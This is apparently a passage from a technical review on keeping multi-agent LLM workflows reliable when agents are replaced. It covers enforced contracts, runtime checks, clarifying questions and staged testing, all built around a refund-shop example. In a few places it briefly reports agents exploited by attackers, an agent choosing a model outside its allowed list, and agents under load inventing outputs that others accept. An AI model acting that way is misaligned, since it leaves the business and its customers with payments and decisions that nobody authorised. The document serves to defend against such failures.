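- **Capability-bound.** The model can't break the rule because it lacks the means to do so.

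Suppose refunds may go only to the card the customer paid with. The shop could put this rule in the payer's prompt, or have a program compare the two card numbers before each payment. The safest option is a payment tool that doesn't accept a card number and always uses the original card. Then a letter can't redirect the money, however the agents interpret it.

When the shop replaces a model, it has to retest every prompt-only rule. The other two levels don't depend on which model is running, although a code check can still have a bug.

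### Expected and implemented contracts in 40 systems

Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex and Gemini CLI. A call site is a place in the code where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. No person sees 71% of the outputs before they take effect, because only the program or another model uses them.

Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which are missing. The researchers therefore worked out two contracts for each call site, using four agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and saw different information:

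1. The first agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve, leaving out the current prompt, format and checks.
2. The second saw only that description and wrote the expected contract. It included a constraint only if it could show a failure that would happen without it, and only if the constraint allowed every legitimate answer.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints the program actually enforced.
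4. The fourth compared the two contracts.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments in all. They did not let the second agent see the code because an analyst who has read it tends to overlook the same things as the programmer.

The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. The most common fault, at 39% of all constraints, was a partial check that covered only some values or some routes through the program. Another 15% were missing from the code. In the remaining failures, the check was in the wrong place or at too weak a level, or the code allowed exactly what the constraint forbade.

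In the same programs, only 26 of the 492 call sites with expected constraints (5.3%) met their whole contract, and the typical site met a third of it. A simple count of checks would miss this, because code at 82% of the call sites checked something both before and after the call.

One reason is that the programs check the form of a reply more carefully than its meaning. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to say whether a topic is appropriate by answering "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it would treat a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval. If a company replaced the model with one that makes the same judgments but words its answers differently, this check could stop working.

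The researchers also tested whether the gaps could cause harm when the programs ran. They first ruled out 83% of the 1,697 gaps, for example because a later check would stop the bad value. They traced 114 of the rest to 60 underlying weaknesses and triggered 38 of these. They patched each of the 38 by enforcing the missing constraint. Every patch stopped the original failure, and 23 also blocked every variant of it. The other 15 weaknesses were harder to close completely, often because enforcing the constraint required judgment about meaning.

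These were mainly security tests. Of the 60 weaknesses, 38 required an attacker, 17 could arise from either an attacker or a model's mistake, and only five involved a mistake alone. In one test that needed no attacker, JARVIS, a system that chooses among other models, picked a model that wasn't on its list of candidates in all five runs.

The researchers also excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a lower-quality result. A wrongly inferred delivery date might have fallen into that group, so the 38 successful patches provide little evidence of how many accidental misreadings a contract would stop.

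In 15 of the 22 cases that the researchers couldn't trigger, the model or the service running it declined to produce the harmful value. A company that replaced the model could lose that protection without changing any code.

### Contracts over sequences of actions

The reader's contract checks one message at a time, but some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, the payer may send money only after an approval, and only once. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a tool that checks such rules against the sequence of an agent's actions.

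Each contract has an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must provide, and a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. The agent satisfies the contract when:

assumption ⇒ guarantee

If the assumption fails, the agent isn't at fault. For the refund shop's payer, the assumption could be that every approval arrives with "needs review" set to "no". When a new assessor sends an approval that still needs review, the check reports a failed assumption, so the shop knows to investigate the assessor, not the payer.

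Both parts consist of simple tests that code can carry out, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, how often, and with what amount. Words such as "always", "until" and "eventually" connect these tests over time. Xiao and colleagues give this guarantee as an example, with no assumption:

(no refund until approval) and always (if refund, then amount ≤ $42)

The software turns the rule into a small state machine and updates it with each proposed action. If an action would break the rule for good, the software blocks it, removes it from the record it is checking, and tells the agent why. A claim might go like this:

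| Proposed action | Approval already given? | Amount within limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Approve the claim | No | Not applicable | Allowed |
| Refund $50 | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Refund $30 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The rule "No refund until approval" also requires that an approval eventually happens, so a claim that the shop rightly rejects would count as a violation when the session ends. Xiao and colleagues also use a form that avoids this by adding "or no refund ever". The shop could also limit the number of refunds to one. But the software counts actions within a session, so if a new model took over the claim in a new session, the shop would have to carry the count over.

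Xiao and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The written procedure allowed some requests and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None (1.96 seconds in total) |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 seconds |
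| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| Contracts checked by code | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

They then replaced the agent's model with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% with the procedure in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with the same contracts as before. The contracts couldn't make the weaker model more capable, though, and the share of allowed tasks it completed fell from 90% to 68%.

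This is direct evidence that a rule in code can keep working after a change of model when the same rule in a prompt doesn't. However, the conditions were favourable because the benchmark supplied its procedures in a structured form that the researchers could convert into contracts, whereas most company policies are in prose. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's software. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind current models, which may follow a long prompt more reliably.

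Song's method puts less weight on the order of actions and checks whether the outcome belongs to a class of acceptable results. In another of Song's data-centre examples, the program has to supply 1,300 kW from two sites with 1,000 kW and 500 kW to spare. Any split passes if it adds up to 1,300 kW and stays within each site's limit. For a refund claim with no delivery date, asking the customer and referring the claim to staff could both be acceptable, but paying based on a guess would not.

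This suits replacements because a new agent may reach a good result by a different route from the old one. When the order of steps matters, such as approval before payment, Song lets the contract require it. Code grades whatever it can, and a model grades the rest, such as whether an explanation follows from the evidence. Song hasn't tested the method with a live model, so there are no results to compare with ContrAgent's.

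### Asking a question before passing a message on

Instead of blocking a doubtful message, the workflow can ask about it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that inspects each handoff and decides whether to ask one of the agents a question. To find out what it should look for, they had annotators classify the errors in 824 cases from agents' logs:

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Share of cases | Settled by one question in later tests |
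|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | The sender passes on a wrong value as fact | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Data gap | The message lacks a necessary detail | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | A name or symbol comes to mean different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The agent lacks the skill for its task | 6.8% | 49.5% |

The last column is generous, because it counts an error as settled if AgentAsk saw no need to ask again.

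In one example of signal corruption, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculated the quarter from the whole book and passed on "50 pages left". AgentAsk asked whether "one quarter" referred to the remainder, and the agent corrected its answer to 60.

At each handoff, AgentAsk receives the task, the message, the two agents involved and some recent context. It then decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask, and what to ask. If it detects no problem, it passes the message on unchanged. In the refund workflow, it might ask the reader, "Did the customer give this delivery date, or did you work it out?"

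Lin and colleagues first trained AgentAsk to imitate a stronger model's questions. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to stop it from questioning everything. AgentAsk received 1 point for a question that made further questions unnecessary, −1 for one that didn't, and 0 for staying silent. It also lost points for asking too often and gained points when the team's final answer was correct.

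Adding AgentAsk to four existing agent frameworks raised their average scores on mathematics, general knowledge and programming by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and AgentAsk ran on the even smaller Qwen3-4B. When GPT-5 generated the questions instead of Qwen3-4B, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points.

The smaller model added much less running time and cost than GPT-5. On school mathematics problems with one framework, AgentAsk raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.9%, while increasing running time by 8% and cost by 4.9%. GPT-5 reached 95.1% but increased running time by 29% and cost by 34%. The paper's abstract reports that AgentAsk adds less than 10% to time and cost, but the detailed results include running time increases of up to 19%.

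Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk on one framework and then used it in others, which suggests it can cope with unfamiliar agents. But they didn't test what happens when someone replaces an agent in a working team. An agent can also answer a question wrongly. If the refund shop's new reader mistakes its inferred date for one the customer gave, it may confirm the date when asked.

### Models as checkers

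A second model can judge whether a quotation supports a date, which ordinary code can't. But it can miss errors too, and it may misread the letter in the same way as the first model.

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker on the same runs, in which one agent listed the user's requirements and another made a decision that had to satisfy them. With Qwen3-8B agents, the code checker caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while the model checker, given the same information, caught 59.0%. Some of the runs included deliberate tampering, so the rates for accidental mistakes could be different.

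The code missed the other 21.3% because the list of requirements was wrong or incomplete. When the researchers supplied a perfect list, no bad decision got through. In the refund workflow, code can confirm that a restriction has all four parts, but it can't detect a restriction that the reader left out.

More structure didn't always help, either. With two other models and no tampering, the workflow broke requirements somewhat more often when it used these checkable lists than when it used ordinary structured messages (11.1% against 2.8% for one model, and 16.7% against 8.3% for the other). The researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

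A model used as a checker can also be too strict. In the customer-service experiment, the second model blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks but let the agent complete only 24% of the allowed ones. A refund shop that used one this strict would send most of its valid claims to staff.

The checker is most likely to repeat the reader's error if both use the same model and the checker sees the reader's answer first. The shop could have the checker extract the delivery date from the letter without seeing the reader's message, then use code to compare the two dates. Weng and colleagues similarly kept one agent from seeing the code. A checker from another developer might make different mistakes, but none of these studies measured how much that helps.

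The checker can be replaced too. If the shop upgrades the reader and the checker to the same new model at the same time, both may make the same mistake, one that the old checker would have caught.

### Missing clauses, false alarms and delay

Contracts cover only what somebody thought to write. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a procedure, their contracts detected 75.1% of the violations. Correcting the software's most important observation raised that rate only to 75.4%. The checks worked as intended, but no contract covered the remaining violations.

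The refund contract also has gaps of this kind. If a customer writes "it came on Tuesday", the contract doesn't specify whether the delivery date is stated or inferred. The gap may go unnoticed until a new reader chooses a different status from the old one. To find missing clauses, the shop can ask someone who knows the refund policy but hasn't seen the prompts to write down what the assessor needs, then compare that list with the contract.

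A contract can also stop work that was fine. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested a product that checks handoffs using only code, in six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. In a demonstration of the product, an agent sends a correctly formatted price with a 40% discount, although the contract allows only 10%. A format check would accept the price, but the contract check stops it.

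In the main tests, however, 35 of the 94 workflow stops by Maat were false alarms caused by faults in its rules. When Elina counted those stops as failed work, the workflows with checks scored lower than those without in four of the six cases.

The first version of Elina's article reported improvements in all six workflows because some of the scoring programs gave full marks for any early stop. After correcting this, Elina found improvements of 8% to 29% in five workflows and almost none in the sixth, but only by leaving out runs where Maat stopped without a valid reason. Elina has since corrected the rules but hasn't yet published results from new live runs.

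False alarms are a particular risk after a replacement. One of Elina's lessons is that a check shouldn't treat the same items in a different order as a change. A new agent may well list items differently from the old one, and a contract that matches the old agent's usual output too closely would block the new agent needlessly.

Some clauses may also matter much less than others. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service conversations against 37 policy rules and found that, on every task, Claude 3.7 failed or broke a rule in at least one of its four attempts. Much of this came from a single rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 19% to 59% of tasks, depending on the field. A company needs to decide which breaches should stop the workflow and which should only be logged.

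There is also some evidence that contracts reduce failures between agents. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent in a software team a contract listing the inputs it needed and the outputs it had to produce. It also structured the agents' messages and required a check before each new stage. Failures fell by 8% to 70%, depending on the task and model. A language model counted the failures. The study didn't test the contracts separately from the other two changes, so we can't tell how much the contracts contributed.

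Checks add less delay if code does most of them. In the customer-service tests, the contracts added about 7% to the time for a typical task, compared with 68% for a second model that judged every call. The refund shop could run the code checks on every claim and use a second model only for large sums or for dates that decide the outcome. Staff time is likely to be the largest cost, since every claim that still fails after its one correction goes to a person.

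The error-rate clause is the only one that no single message can break. A reader that makes unflagged errors in 6% of claims could send hundreds of messages that pass every code check. To find out whether a new reader stays below 2%, someone has to compare a large sample of its messages with the original letters.

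## Testing a replacement before it is admitted

A contract can stop bad messages once a new agent is working, but by then customers' claims depend on that agent. The refund shop can find many problems earlier by testing in stages. It should start with tests that take little effort and can't affect anyone, and finish with a small number of real claims.

### Eight steps to admission

| Step | Misreadings it can catch | What it can miss |
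|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the declared interfaces | A new unit, a renamed field, or a score whose description now mentions fraud | Changes the supplier hasn't declared |
| 2. Replay recorded inputs | Delivery dates that the new reader fills in and the old one left empty | Effects on later steps |
| 3. Run the neighbours' own tests | An "approved" that no longer means the payer can pay | Needs that nobody has written down |
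| 4. Run the whole workflow with test accounts | An instruction to wait that disappears between the reader and the payer | Problems that the test cases don't raise |
| 5. Inject faults | An error message that the next agent treats as an answer | Faults that nobody thought to try |
| 6. Run the new agent beside the old one without letting it act | Misreadings of unusual letters that the saved ones don't include | Reactions of customers and staff |
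| 7. Give the new agent a small share of real claims | A "done" that staff wrongly take to mean the customer has the money | Rare errors, and harm that takes weeks to appear |
| 8. Keep a way back | None, but it limits how many claims a misreading affects | Payments that have already gone out |

If the shop edits the new agent's prompt to get it through one step, the shop should repeat the earlier steps, because editing the prompt also replaces the agent.

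### Interface checks, replay and the neighbours' tests

Software can do much of the first step. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP04 Standardize communication protocols*, a guide for companies that build agents, recommends registering a schema for each kind of message and running automated contract tests to block any release that breaks the protocol. AWS says this lets companies replace agents without rewriting the ones that depend on them. But the guide mostly covers schemas, error codes and retry rules, so someone at the shop should also read the old and new descriptions side by side.

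The reader handles each letter in a single step, so it is well suited to replay. The shop can give the old and new readers the same few hundred letters, compare their outputs field by field, and have a staff member read the letters where the outputs differ. This finds both negative flips and changes in how the reader marks doubt.

Replay is much less reliable for an agent that takes many steps, because each action changes what the agent sees next. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly a recording stops matching what a new model would do, using coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. Gonuguntla restored the files to their state 30% or 70% of the way through a recorded run, then let the other model continue. After a swap at 30%, the new model typically departed from the recording so soon that only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded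 steps were still valid, compared with 34% to 39% after a swap at 70%.

The swap wasn't the only reason parts of the recording became invalid. When the larger model continued its own run from the early point, 74% of the recording stayed valid. When the smaller model did the same, only 27% did, although both ran at a setting meant to remove randomness. Gonuguntla also used recordings to predict which swaps would solve their task. The models rarely solved anything, so only five cases had a predicted or actual success, and the prediction was wrong in all five.

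Replay can also mislead when the new component is a check on the agent. In *agent-risk* (2026), recorded runs were consistent with how often a new check stopped the agent when the prompt didn't mention the check, but more runs ended early than predicted from the recordings when the prompt announced it. If the shop might change models in the middle of a claim, it also needs the handoff regression that Khraishi and colleagues propose.

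The neighbours' tests apply the substitution rule directly. Software engineers call the method consumer-driven contract testing. The team whose program uses a component writes tests for what that program needs, and the component's developers run them before each release. At the shop, whoever maintains the payer would write tests for the assessor. One test might fail any message marked "approved" whose "needs review" field contains "yes".

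In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen and colleagues describe their earlier study comparing such tests with format checks on programs that needed repair after an update to Python or Node.js. Checking that the repaired program ran and returned the right types of data let through 80% of the wrong repairs, while testing for what the program's users required let through 36%.

### Inputs that reveal a change

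A test can check the right requirement and still miss a problem if its inputs don't trigger the behavior that changed. For example, a newer version of Python adds decimal fractions more accurately, so a total may no longer match the one stored in a ledger. Many price lists give the same total in both versions, so the test needs a list whose total differs between them.

This helps explain why 41% of wrong repairs passed on typical inputs. When Chen and colleagues added one input per task, based on the release note describing the change, only 6.5% of the wrong repairs passed. The tests rejected about 1% of the correct repairs, with or without the extra input.

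A model can write the extra inputs instead of an expert. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote up to three per task after seeing the release note, the requirement and a typical example, but not the program. With these inputs, 7.0% of the wrong repairs passed. The researchers also asked the model to mark any input for which the old program's answer no longer applied. Leaving out the marked inputs raised the share that passed to 15.7%, because many of them revealed the change.

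It also helps to combine inputs from different sources. The researchers added 297 wrong repairs that were especially hard to detect, nearly all of which passed on typical inputs. Testing with the release-note input reduced the number that passed to 31, and adding the model's inputs reduced it to 10.

The researchers also had models write whole programs instead of choosing from the fixed code fragments:

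| Model that wrote the program | Wrong programs that passed on typical inputs | With the release-note input too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's figures are rough because only 23 of its 199 working programs were wrong. But they suggest that a stronger model's remaining errors can be harder to detect, so the shop shouldn't relax its tests just because a new agent is more capable. It also shouldn't rely on tests the new agent writes for itself. The models' own tests rejected between 13% and 65% of their correct programs because the tests contained wrong expected answers.

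Few agents come with release notes as precise as Python's, but the shop can write its own notes from the differences it finds in the first two steps. For a new reader, the test letters should include some with no delivery date, some about orders that arrived in two deliveries, and some with vague phrases such as "it came on Tuesday". The old reader's output can serve as the expected answer only where a person has confirmed it was right.

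### How many runs a test needs

An agent can handle a letter correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so the shop has to compare success rates. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the shop wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). The number of runs for each version is:

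n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The number rises steeply as the difference gets smaller:

| Change to detect | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| Success falls from 90% to 85% | about 680 |
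| Success falls from 90% to 88% | about 3,800 |
| Unflagged errors rise from 2% to 6% | about 370 |

The last row shows the earlier example, in which the new reader was more accurate but flagged none of its errors. To detect the rise in unflagged errors, someone has to compare about 370 messages from each reader with the original letters.

With only 100 runs per version, the shop would detect the fall from 90% to 85% less than one time in five, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the new version is as good as the old one. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail.

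The shop can save runs by giving both versions the same claims and comparing their results claim by claim. Suppose that, of all the claims, the new version fails on 7% that the old one got right and succeeds on 2% that the old one got wrong. The net fall is still 5 points, but about 280 claims are now enough to detect it. The claims must all be different, since running one letter 280 times would reveal little about how the versions handle other letters.

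Another way to save runs is to check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The stopping rule must account for the repeated checks, or there will be too many false alarms. In Bhardwaj's experiments with five models, this method cut the number of runs by 78%.

The cost of testing depends mainly on the agent. Bhardwaj's 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, but a complex run on a leading model can cost $5 to $15. At that price, 680 runs of each version would cost roughly $7,000 to $20,000.

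Rare failures are a different problem. Suppose a new payer makes no mistakes in 300 runs. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The shop can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A payer that paid 0.8% of claims twice would still have about a 9% chance of completing 300 runs without a double payment. Making a second payment impossible in code is safer than relying on test runs.

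### From the whole workflow to real claims

Agents that pass their own tests can still fail when combined, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. They suggest starting in an isolated environment with few agents and a limited set of actions, then adding more as confidence grows.

The simulated services in that environment need to reject whatever the real ones would reject. In a sample of six public tasks, Chen and colleagues found three repairs that seemed to work but were wrong. All three reused an old token where the task required a fresh login, and the simulated service accepted it. If the real payment service rejects a second refund for the same claim, the shop's test version should too.

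For the next step, Reid and colleagues suggest injecting faults where agents exchange messages or call tools, such as delayed replies, corrupted results and contradictory answers. The shop could delay the payment company's reply to see whether the payer sends the money again, or supply two different order totals to see whether the assessor notices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a scenario that such tests could reproduce, in which agents under heavy load begin to invent outputs and agents downstream accept them as true.

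The new agent can then process live claims beside the old one, with only the old one's decisions taking effect. The shop has to disconnect the new agent from every system that takes action, including email to customers. This test works well for a reader, which only needs the letter, but less well for an assessor that asks questions, because customers answer only the questions the old assessor sends.

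Giving the new agent real claims removes that limit but exposes customers to its mistakes. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims a day and gives the new reader 5% of them. The new reader would take just over a week to receive 370 claims, and would make about 22 unflagged errors if its rate of such errors were 6%. Running beside the old reader, it could process 370 claims in a morning without harming anyone. The shop should therefore measure error rates before the release and use the real claims to look for problems that depend on people's reactions. Each claim should stay with one version from start to finish, so that no agent has to continue another's work.

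The shop should also prepare to switch back by keeping the old prompt, harness and tool versions, and confirming that the old model is still available. Switching back carries the same risks as any other replacement. The old assessor might misread claims that the new one has begun, and a waiting tool call might run on an older server, as in the GitHub case. Sending unfinished claims to staff avoids both problems.

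### What caused the improvement

A new component may not be the reason a workflow improves, because companies often change other things at the same time. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) reviews what published comparisons can establish about whether the component caused the improvement. Zhang and Chang searched the literature in September 2026, mapped 348 studies and examined 94 comparison records in detail. Their review covers parts of an agent that make a particular decision, such as a router that chooses a model or a monitor that issues warnings. It doesn't cover replacing whole agents, so it applies only indirectly to the shop's new assessor.

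Only 33 of the 94 records compared the results of tasks that agents had actually carried out. Most of the others measured something narrower, such as whether the component selected the right tool. Of the 33 comparisons, 14 reported the uncertainty of the difference:

- nine favoured the new component;
- one favoured the old component;
- one found the new component not appreciably worse;
- three were inconclusive.

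Zhang and Chang didn't select the records at random, so these counts don't show how often replacements help.

Measuring a component alone can be misleading. In one comparison, a new version of a component called SchemaRouter chose the right data fields more accurately (0.75 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the agent that used those fields gave fewer correct answers (56% against 71%).

To separate the causes of a gain, Zhang and Chang distinguish a component's decision rule from the response, which is what the rest of the system does after each decision. If μ is the average success rate, the total gain is:

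[μ(new rule, new response) − μ(old rule, new response)] + [μ(old rule, new response) − μ(old rule, old response)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new rule and the second is the effect of the new response. For example, suppose the refund shop replaces the checker that sends doubtful messages back to the reader. It also replaces the bare reply "rejected" with one that explains the problem. In this invented case, the shop handles these shares of claims correctly:

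| | Reply says only "rejected" | Reply explains the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Old checker | 70% | 78% |
| New checker | 68% | 80% |

The two changes together raise success from 70% to 80%. Under the formula, the new checker accounts for 2 of those points and the new reply for 8. But if the shop installed the new checker and kept the old reply, success would fall by 2 points. The shop would learn this only by testing that combination too.

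The study *Outcome Monitors* added a monitor and recovery instructions to workflows with faults, and the number of completed workflows rose from 35 to 90 out of 320, a gain of 17.2 percentage points. In a separate experiment with constant warnings, fuller recovery instructions raised completions from 30 to 43 out of 114, a gain of 11.4 points. The 5.8-point difference between these gains can't be credited to the monitor because, as Zhang and Chang explain, the experiments used different workflows and different rules for when to warn.

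A more direct test changed only the timing of the warnings. Agents completed 33 workflows with the monitor's timing and 32 with the warnings moved to other steps. The part of the gain that the researchers could trace therefore came from the recovery instructions. The study didn't test whether the monitor was better than a simpler rule at choosing which workflows needed a warning.

### Components from outside the company

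The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends keeping a registry of trusted third-party components, limiting agents to approved versions of approved tools, and checking these regularly. It also refers buyers to standards for a software bill of materials, a list of the packages inside a product. Such a list could help the shop notice a change that pinning the main version number would miss. The agencies also recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and independence at each phase, and keeping a way to return to a version known to work.

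In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Even with a privilege review, the shop still needs the eight steps to find out what a component's messages mean. The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which may rule out an agent that sends money without review.

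How many of the steps the shop can carry out depends on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguish three tiers of governance:

| Tier | Example from the refund shop | What the shop can test |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The reader, assessor and payer | The whole workflow |
| Federated governance: several organisations follow shared rules | The shop's agent and the courier's agent | Its own agent alone, and the whole workflow only with the courier's help |
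| Open environment: no common rules bind the agents | A customer's personal agent writes the refund claim | Its own agents, against imitations of customers' agents |

A supplier's assessor can still belong to the first tier, because Reid and colleagues treat a company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The shop can test how the assessor works with the agents it exchanges data with directly, but the shop may need the supplier's agreement to keep an old version or receive notice of changes.

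In the second tier, neither organisation can see inside the other's agent or put a copy of it in its own test environment. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the shared agreement require joint tests in which both agents run under realistic conditions and both organisations see the results. The shop and the courier could book a test return with the deadline "10 December" and compare what each agent does with it. Methods for such tests are still being developed.

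If the courier refuses, the shop can build an imitation of the courier's agent, but this is a poor test for misreadings. The shop's engineers would probably give the imitation their own understanding of "deadline", so the test wouldn't show that the courier's agent interprets the word differently.

In an open environment, the shop doesn't know which agents it will meet. Reid and colleagues advise treating them all as untrusted and testing against hostile ones. Because these tests go out of date as other people's agents change, Reid and colleagues also recommend updating them and comparing the current results of the shop's own agent with its earlier ones. If the reader makes more errors on the same saved letters, it has probably changed. If it makes more errors only on new letters, what customers or their agents send is more likely to have changed.
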